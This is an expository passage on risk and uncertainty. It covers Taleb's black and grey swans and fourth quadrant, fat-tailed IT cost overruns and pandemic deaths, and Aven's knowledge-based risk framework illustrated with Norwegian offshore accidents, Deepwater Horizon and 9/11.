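Fat tails and black swans are separate ideas, though readers often confuse them. Someone who uses a power law expects an occasional enormous loss, even without knowing its date or size. Taleb calls such an event a grey swan and gives earthquakes, bestselling books and stock market crashes as examples. Kutler (2021), in *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, quotes him describing grey swans as "modelable extreme events" and saying that a black swan "is about unknown unknowns".

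Here too the colour depends on the observer, since a crash that is a grey swan to an analyst with a power law is a black swan to one who relies on the bell curve. The term "black swan" therefore covers two mistakes that call for different remedies. The analyst with the bell curve needs a better distribution, but the turkey could not have predicted its slaughter from a better distribution of meal sizes.

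### The fourth quadrant

Taleb begins his practical advice by classifying decisions. Some have simple payoffs, which depend only on whether an event happens, as in a bet on a football match. Others have complex payoffs, which also depend on the event's size.

| | Thin tails | Fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple payoff** | First quadrant: statistics works very well | Second quadrant: a well-studied problem, but few real decisions |
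| **Complex payoff** | Third quadrant: statistics works surprisingly well | Fourth quadrant: do not rely on statistical claims |

War shows why the fourth quadrant is difficult. Taleb estimates that a war that kills more than 5 million people should be expected to kill around 10 million, and one that kills more than 500 million should be expected to kill a billion. Someone who correctly predicts a war therefore still knows little about how much damage it will do. By contrast, the number of years a person can expect to live falls with age, from about 79 for a newborn girl in a rich country to 4.7 for a woman of 90.

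Taleb advises people facing fourth-quadrant decisions to limit how much an event can hurt them instead of trying to predict it. He recommends keeping spare capacity and savings, avoiding heavy borrowing, and, where possible, capping the losses an extreme event can cause, which he calls "clipping" the tail. Capping the losses moves the decision into the third quadrant.

An insurer can do this by capping its payouts. Suppose losses follow a power law with a minimum of $1 million, and the insurer does not know whether α is 1.5 or 1. Without a cap, the expected payout per loss is $3 million if α is 1.5 and infinite if α is 1. With a cap of $100 million, those figures become $2.8 million and $5.6 million. The insurer can survive not knowing α by charging for the higher figure, and the cap limits the payout whatever causes the loss, including causes nobody has listed. The customer still bears any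 loss above $100 million.

The advice also leaves open how much protection to buy. Taleb compares spare capacity to a financial option, which costs money even if the owner never uses it. A bank that held enough cash to survive anything could hardly lend, so banks still have to judge which losses are worth guarding against. Wardman and Mythen (2016), in *Risk Communication*, add that a preoccupation with worst cases can be dangerous. They cite US Vice President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine", which called for action on threats to national security even when they were very unlikely.

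### IT projects and pandemics

Some of the best data on fat tails come from computer projects. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) compared the budgets and final costs of 1,471 projects, 92 per cent of them from public agencies. The average overrun was 27 per cent, but one project in six overran by 200 per cent on average. Those projects account for more than the whole average overrun, so the others must have come in about 8 per cent under budget on average. In one case, the clothing company Levi Strauss budgeted less than $5 million for a new system and took a charge of $192.5 million.

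Flyvbjerg and Budzier used "black swans" in a different sense from Taleb's, for the sixth of projects with the worst overruns. Overruns that affect one project in six are neither rare nor outside what past data suggest. Analysts can count them, so they are closer to what Knight called risk.

In a larger study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) tested the shape of the tail using cost overrun data for 4,677 projects. The median project cost its budgeted amount, but on average, projects cost 1.8 times their budgets. In the most extreme case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000. A power law fitted the projects that cost more than twice their budgets, and it fitted the data better than a log-normal distribution, a common alternative with a finite mean and variance. The fitted α, in the sense used here, was about 1.3, which implies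 a finite mean and an infinite variance. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the cause is that components depend on each other, so a fault in one can set off faults in many.

An α of 1.3 implies that projects that cost more than twice their budget end up costing nearly nine times the budget on average. But when the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, the estimates of α typically ranged from about 1.15 to 1.55. Those two values imply average costs of about 15 and 6 times the budget, respectively, so the average size of a bad overrun is uncertain even with thousands of cases.

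Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied deaths in 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years. One of their checks divides the largest death toll by the sum of all the tolls. If the mean is finite, this ratio should shrink towards zero as cases accumulate. The pandemic data looked like those of a distribution with an infinite mean. A pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so they adjusted for that limit and concluded that the risk is large but finite. They warned against comparing pandemic deaths with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, whose distributions have thin tails.

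Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, questioned whether the data could show an infinite mean. Corral simulated 72 events from a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, and ran the same checks on them. If the checks give similar results for such a distribution, they cannot establish that the mean is infinite. Taleb's writing supports part of this objection, since he argues that many distributions can fit the same events but imply different extremes. He also notes that a log-normal distribution with a high variance behaves much like a very fat-tailed one, so a planner may have to prepare for enormous pandemics in either case.

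### Objections from statisticians

Statisticians who reviewed the book in *The American Statistician* in 2007 replied that their field already had methods for extremes. Taleb answered in 2008 that he had never disagreed with statisticians, only with bankers, economists and others who misuse statistical tools. By 2020 he was also criticising "traditional statisticians" for switching to a fat-tailed distribution while keeping the same tests and measures. The reviewers have a good case about grey swans. The studies of IT projects and pandemics, one of them Taleb's own, both used established statistical methods.

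Dennis Lindley, who named Cromwell's rule, went further in a 2008 review and argued that probability theory can handle black swans as well. He treated each swan as an independent trial with a fixed but unknown chance of being white. If someone starts out thinking every value of that chance equally likely and then sees *n* white swans, the probability that the next *m* are all white is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

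After an observer has seen 1,000 white swans, the next one is 99.9 per cent likely to be white. But the probability that the next 10,000 are all white is only 9 per cent, so the observer should expect a swan of another colour eventually, and needs no special theory of extremes to reach that conclusion.

The calculation is correct but, like Cromwell's rule, it covers only possibilities that the observer has already listed. It also assumes that the chance stays fixed. A turkey using the same formula would be 99.9 per cent sure of its next meal on the evening of day 1,000, because the formula does not account for a planned slaughter date.

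### Warning signs and perfect storms

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, objected in 2012 that people were using "black swan" as an excuse for waiting until an accident happened. Many supposed black swans had given warning signs, and others were "perfect storms", rare combinations of events that people already knew about. The term "perfect storm" comes from a 1991 storm off New England in which three weather systems combined and did far more damage than they would have done one after another.

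Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, restates the case for calculating such risks. An analyst can estimate the probability of a combination that has never occurred from what is known about its parts:

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*).

The second term is easy to get wrong. Suppose two backup generators each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, both will fail in one emergency in a million. But if one emergency in 10,000 involves a flood that disables both, the chance is at least 100 times as high. The failure of both generators would look like a black swan to an analyst who had assumed independence, although floods and generator failures were both familiar.

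Paté-Cornell's example of ignored warnings is the 2010 BP oil disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, which followed several near misses. Her other main example, the 2011 tsunami that struck the Fukushima nuclear plant, is a less clear case. Records going back to the year 840 showed that very large earthquakes in the area had become more frequent, but the analysis she cites came out after the accident. Taleb warns about this kind of hindsight in the third part of his definition.

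Taleb objects to assigning probabilities to rare events mainly because the record is too short. He suggests that estimating the frequency of an event that happens once in 1,000 days takes about 3,000 days of data, and that one that happens once in 5,000 days takes 15,000 or more. Paté-Cornell's method needs less data on the whole event because it works from the event's parts. Like Kaplan and Garrick's method, it still starts from a list of scenarios, and she acknowledges that new information may reveal a scenario nobody had envisioned.

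### Was COVID-19 a black swan?

Taleb said in 2020 that the COVID-19 pandemic was a white swan, not the black swan many people called it, because a global pandemic was certain to happen sooner or later. The record mostly supports him. As Kutler notes, infectious disease had been on the World Economic Forum's lists of global risks since 2006, and the World Health Organization warned in 2019 that the world was not prepared. The strategist Michele Wucker calls obvious dangers like this one that people ignore "gray rhinos."

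Taleb's denial that the pandemic was a black swan is slightly at odds with his own prologue, which names epidemics among the things that "follow these Black Swan dynamics". That passage may only be about how suddenly epidemics grow and how much damage they do. But if the exact timing and scale of this pandemic were still unpredictable, it was a grey swan, and "white" overstates how much anyone knew.

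The dispute also shows that a definition that depends on the observer is hard to apply. In 2019, a restaurant owner who had never imagined that a government might close every restaurant in the country was in the turkey's position, while a health ministry with a pandemic plan was not. Taleb's flat denial that the pandemic was a black swan makes sense only as a judgment about governments and large companies, which had access to the warnings and a duty to read them.

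The same approach gives a less clear answer for the attacks of 11 September 2001. The insurance broker Aon classes them as a grey swan, reasoning that the threat of a large al-Qaeda attack was well known. Taleb calls them a black swan for the victims. But Aon is describing a broad category of attack, and someone who expected a large bomb might never have thought of airliners being used as missiles. Whether an event was on the list can therefore depend on how specifically the list describes possible events.

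## Aven's account of risk, knowledge and surprise, 2010s to 2026

The turkey and the butcher would have assessed the same day differently because they knew different things. Terje Aven, a risk scholar at the University of Stavanger in Norway, includes the assessor's knowledge in every description of risk. Much of this work concerns the Norwegian offshore oil industry, where engineers have to plan for accidents that their platforms have never had.

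### Consequences, uncertainty and knowledge

Aven defines risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them, written (*C*, *U*). *C* stands for whatever will actually happen, including events nobody has thought of, and *U* for the fact that nobody yet knows what that will be. The definition does not mention probability. A new type of oil platform with no accident record has uncertainty but no risk under Knight's definition, whereas under Aven's it has risk whether or not anyone can measure it. Norway's petroleum regulator uses almost the same definition as Aven.

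To describe a risk, an analyst needs three things, written (*C′*, *Q*, *K*):

- *C′* is the set of consequences the analyst has specified, such as a number of deaths.
- *Q* is a measure of the uncertainty, usually a probability.
- *K* is the background knowledge, meaning the data, models, assumptions and judgments behind the other two.

An unknown unknown can be part of *C* but never of *C′*, because an analyst can only specify events that have come to mind.

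The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's report *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven was a key contributor, gives an example of a subjective probability. An analyst wants to know how likely a large leak is on one platform next year. The records show about 2 large leaks per 100 platform-years, but this platform has had quite a lot of small ones, so the analyst settles on 5 in 100. This probability is written P(*A* | *K*), where *A* is the leak and *K* is the analyst's background knowledge. Someone with different background knowledge could reasonably give another figure.

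### Two coins and an acceptance rule

Suppose you are about to toss an ordinary coin. You give heads a probability of 0.5, and your knowledge is strong because the coin is symmetrical and you have seen many like it. Now suppose you can't see the coin and don't know whether it is normal. Most people would still say 0.5, but that probability would be based on very little knowledge.

As with Ellsberg's urns, the probability alone does not show the difference between the two coins, but new evidence would. If both came up heads ten times in a row, you would still give the ordinary coin a probability of heads of about 0.5. For the unseen coin, if you had started by thinking every possible bias equally likely, the formula Lindley used for swans would now give 11/12, or about 92 per cent. A Bayesian can therefore describe the two coins without a separate rating of knowledge. The rating is more useful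 when the knowledge contains a mistake that the calculation does not allow for. For example, an analysis of bus accidents may assume that all passengers wear seat belts when only a few do.

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association tells analysts to judge the strength of knowledge by asking how reliable the assumptions are, how good the data and models are, whether the experts agree, how well the phenomena are understood, and whether all this has been thoroughly reviewed. It gives no scoring scale, so two teams could give the same answers and still choose different ratings.

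The rating can change a decision. Companies commonly accept a risk if its calculated probability is below a set limit. The association proposes a stricter rule:

| Calculated probability | Strong knowledge | Moderate knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the limit | accept | accept | do not rely on the calculation |
| Moderately or slightly below the limit | accept | reduce the risk | reduce the risk |
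| Above the limit | reduce the risk | reduce the risk | reduce the risk |

Suppose the limit for a major fire is 1 in 10,000 per year and the analysts calculate 0.8 in 10,000. Under the usual rule, the company can accept this risk, but under the new one it has to reduce the risk unless the knowledge is strong. Poor knowledge can only make the decision more cautious, since a risk above the limit is unacceptable however strong the knowledge is. The association criticises the usual rule as arbitrary, but its own version also depends on judgment, because it does not define "wide margin" or "strong knowledge".

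### Three types of black swan

Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, divides black swans, in his wider sense of the term, into three types:

- events unknown to everyone, such as a new type of virus
- events that other people know about but the analysts do not
- events that the analysts know about but consider so unlikely that they disregard them

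Aven reserves "unknown unknown" for events unknown to everyone, and calls events unknown to the analyst but known to others "unknown knowns". The broader sense of "unknown unknown" used so far covers both.

The association's example is a container of water that people drink from every day. One day John drinks from it and the liquid is poisonous. If he had never considered this possibility, although others knew it could happen, the poisoning was an unknown known. Suppose instead that a risk analysis had listed several poisons that might get into the container and ruled one out on physical grounds. If that poison turns up, the analysts had identified the event but wrongly disregarded it.

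A leak on Norway's Ula P platform in 2012 is an example of an unknown known. After workers saw liquid seeping from a valve, a team assessed the risk and decided that a replacement could wait until a later shutdown. The liquid was hot, salty water that was corroding the bolts, which eventually broke. Nobody on the team knew about this kind of corrosion, although specialists elsewhere in the company did, and it had already broken two of four bolts in an earlier case on the same platform.

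Until about 1960, engineers believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this belief, but they had used too little gas. A detonation can sustain itself only if the gas cloud reaches a certain width, which varies by gas. Later trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open air. People had considered such an explosion and ruled it out, so it fits best among the events that analysts disregard, though in this case no one else knew better.

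The gas example also shows a weakness in rating the strength of knowledge. An analyst in 1955 who asked whether the experts agreed and whether experiments supported them would have found that both were true, and would probably have rated the knowledge as strong. To find the mistake, the analyst would have had to ask whether the test clouds were as large as a real leak.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 shows how familiar events can combine into a surprise. Any analyst of offshore drilling would list a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well. In this one, four things went wrong:

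- The crew misjudged the results of a pressure test.
- They did not notice fluid entering the well, although the data showed it.
- The system for diverting gas away from the rig could not do so.
- The device meant to cut the pipe and seal the well failed.

The association counts this as a black swan because an analyst who had thought of the combination would normally have dismissed it as too unlikely. As with the two backup generators, a very low probability would depend on treating the failures as independent. But investigators found that the crew was poorly trained and that the organisation had "forgotten to be afraid", and either problem could have made both human errors more likely.

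### Why an accident surprises a platform but not an industry

Suppose a platform has ten accident scenarios, each with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. Its manager might reasonably regard every one of them as negligible. An industry with 100 such platforms faces 10,000 of these small chances over ten years. If they are independent, the probability of at least one major accident is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

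An accident on some platform should therefore not surprise a regulator, although it would surprise the people on that platform. If every manager disregards all ten scenarios, the industry disregards an accident that is more likely than not. The association adds that nothing makes the accident inevitable, and that each platform can still aim to avoid one.

### Remedies

Aven argues that the three types of black swan need different measures. Outside review can uncover what other people know. On Ula, the company's materials specialist would probably have recognised the corrosion but did not take part in the assessment. The association's checklist therefore includes the question of whether outsiders have looked for gaps in the team's knowledge.

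When analysts have dismissed an event as negligible, they can check their assumptions by listing them, asking how each could be wrong, alone or together with others, and working out what would follow. Aven also suggests asking experts from outside the team to review the events with the lowest risk ratings and look for past cases and arguments that such events could happen.

These checks cannot find an event unknown to everyone, but people may still notice its early signs. Before the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, one of its gas flares was making more noise than usual. On Deepwater Horizon, the crew ignored rising pressure in the drill pipe and other signals for more than 40 minutes. Crews can't investigate every unusual sign, and the association warns against becoming oversensitive. People may also misunderstand a sign they notice, as the team on Ula did when it saw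 the leaking valve.

Another defence is resilience, the ability to cope with events that nobody defined in advance. The drilling rig Ocean Ranger capsized after its ballast control failed, and its designers had included no reserve buoyancy. Reserve buoyancy would have helped regardless of how the water got in. But resilience is hard to measure. The association compares it to a lecturer's ability to handle unexpected questions, which trial lectures can test only in part.

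The evidence that these remedies prevent accidents comes from reviews of past failures. The association reviewed several accidents and leaks against five principles of "collective mindfulness", such as paying attention to small failures and deferring to whoever has the expertise. Researchers derived these principles from organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents. The association found at least one breach in each case and several in some. It also described three incidents in which risk assessments had been missing or inadequate, including an oil spill of about 4,400 cubic metres in 2007.

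The association acknowledges that such findings benefit from hindsight. It did not check how often platforms without accidents breached the same principles, or whether accidents became rarer where companies adopted the approach. The remedies are sensible, but nobody has shown how much they reduce accidents. On Ula, one phone call might have been enough.

### Should "black swan" cover all three types?

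Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, proposed restricting the term "black swan" to unknown unknowns. They used cases to argue that the wider definition can mislead people and is counterproductive in risk management. Under that definition, for example, the company could call the Ula leak a black swan because its team had not heard of the corrosion, which would make a failure to ask colleagues sound like bad luck. Paté-Cornell had similarly complained about people who use the term as an excuse.

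Aven kept the wider definition. He argued that the types should be considered separately because they require different measures, and a definition limited to events unknown to everyone would leave out most of what an oil company can act on. The 2017 report also says that people who excuse themselves by calling an event unthinkable must first show that they tried to learn more, since what is unknown to them may be known to others.

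This answers the objection for readers who know the three types. Most people take "black swan" to mean that nobody could have known, so Haugen and Vinnem's narrower use is safer for them. A company that reports an accident could avoid this misunderstanding by saying which type of black swan it was, although the type may be unclear. For example, the association classes the attacks of 11 September 2001 as events known to others, because the attackers knew, but says they might also be events judged negligible, because analysts had considered similar scenarios.

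### Unknowledge and expected values

Shackle called what people do not know "unknowledge". *Out of sight but still in mind* (Derbyshire and Aven, 2024) gives unknowledge a separate place in the description of a risk, which becomes (*C′*, *Q*, *K*, *UK*, *T*). *UK* stands for relevant knowledge that the assessors lack, and *T* for how their knowledge and its gaps change over time. Derbyshire and Aven accept that the older description already covers these gaps implicitly, but they worry that officials who read an assessment full of evidence may forget to ask what is missing.

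They include time because a decision or discovery can create new unknowns. The COVID-19 vaccines, for example, raised questions about how many people would accept them and what side effects they might have. An assessment can also change the event it describes. If the Bank of England published strong evidence of a coming credit crisis, regulators might prevent it, or frightened customers might cause a run on the banks.

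Derbyshire and Aven's main example is again Britain's delay in imposing a quarantine in early 2020. The government relied partly on an estimate of how many hospital patients would need intensive care, which drew on Chinese data. Figures from Italy then suggested that the estimate was too low. Derbyshire and Aven argue that the government might have locked down earlier if it had explicitly considered the unknowns, such as whether British patients would need more intensive care. But people could already ask these questions, and an honest rating of the Chinese data might also have raised them. A heading for unknowledge can prompt assessors to search for gaps, but they can list only those they think of.

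Like Kaplan and Garrick, Aven objects to reducing a risk to its expected value. A typical bus accident causes a few injuries, but some kill many people, and the average conceals this. In 2025 he argued for an "uncertainty-based risk perspective", which gives less weight to averages and more to surprises and extremes. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, a 2025 article he co-wrote with Derbyshire, Dhami and others, concludes that such developments make Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty redundant. In a sense, though, the distinction remains, because Aven would still separate Knight's perfect die from his manufacturer's guess, but by the strength of the knowledge behind the probability rather than by whether anyone could measure it.

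### Asking for surprising numbers

Derbyshire and colleagues also tested a way to make people consider more extreme outcomes. In a common form of scenario planning, participants draw a diagram of causes and then choose the two most extreme outcomes that are "still plausible". The researchers suspected that the word "plausible" leads people to choose outcomes similar to those they have already seen.

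In September 2021, 264 people with university degrees took part in an online experiment. They saw diagrams of what drives COVID-19 deaths and house prices, along with the latest figures (2,989 deaths in England in August 2021 and a median UK house price of £264,244). They then gave a high and a low value for a date six or twelve months ahead. In a 3 by 2 design, each person was asked for "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values, and the diagrams were either simple or complex.

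For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £193,000 for "surprising", £91,000 for "plausible" and £76,000 for "probable". The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers.

| Comparison | House prices | COVID-19 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| "Surprising" wider than "plausible" | 0.66 | 0.29 |
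| "Surprising" wider than "probable" | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| "Plausible" wider than "probable" | 0.27 | 0.19 (not significant) |

By the usual conventions, the effects of "surprising" are medium to large for house prices and small for deaths. Diagram complexity made no significant difference. The abstract reports no significant difference between "plausible" and "probable", but the results section reports a small one for house prices.

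Two of these results are fragile. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction. In two-sided tests, the p-values would be about 0.06 for the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" for deaths and about 0.08 for the difference between "plausible" and "probable" for house prices, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The experiment shows that the wording matters, but this is not very surprising, because people asked for surprising numbers should give less ordinary ones. Derbyshire and colleagues did not test whether the wider ranges were more accurate. Widening a range can always capture more outcomes, but it gives planners less information. The participants were also not experts in either subject, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas real scenario exercises can take a group several days. The researchers supplied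 the causes and asked only for numbers. More extreme house prices may help someone prepare for a grey swan, but the task did not ask anyone to think of a new kind of event.

### Connecting the assessors

In *Looking for a Straw in a Haystack*, Derbyshire and Aven (2026) make a proposal that deals more directly with new kinds of event. They start from the attacks of 11 September 2001. American intelligence officers knew about suicide attacks and about hijackings, but did not combine the two into the idea of a suicide hijacking. At least 13 government agencies were responsible for assessing terrorist threats, and they shared too little of what they knew.

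Pooling all the facts would not have been enough, because there are too many ways to connect them. Four facts have 6 possible links and so 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. Ten facts have 45 possible links and about 35 trillion possible patterns. The official commission on the attacks recommended more central control of intelligence. Derbyshire and Aven recommend the opposite, a network in which people who see a threat differently regularly come across each other's ideas.

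They take its design from the mathematics of "small-world" networks. In a circle of 500 assessors, each is in contact with the five nearest people on either side. Two-thirds of the possible links among any person's contacts exist, so close colleagues share information easily, but news takes 50 steps to reach the far side of the circle. Replacing between 1 and 10 per cent of the links with links to people chosen at random leaves most groups of colleagues intact, but the new links act as shortcuts and sharply reduce the average number of steps between assessors.

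Derbyshire and Aven attribute this partly to a few members with very many contacts. In the standard model, the random shortcuts are enough without such members. The difference matters for building the network, because a few dominant members would bring back some of the centralisation that the proposal is meant to avoid.

Nobody has yet tested whether assessors in such a network anticipate more surprises. The main example also suggests that bringing ideas together may not be enough. The North American Aerospace Defense Command had already combined the two ideas before the attacks, in simulations of airliners used as missiles. Derbyshire and Aven recognise more generally that people who spot an early sign often fail to interest those in charge.

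A network that produces many new ideas also needs a way to decide which ones deserve attention. Derbyshire (2026), in *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown*, looks for one in C–K theory, which explains how designers develop products whose parts may not exist yet. A new possibility is credible only if it has some connection to present knowledge. A suicide hijacking would have met that condition easily, because both of its parts had happened before. An open-air gas explosion would have met it less easily in 1955, because the experiments seemed to rule it out.
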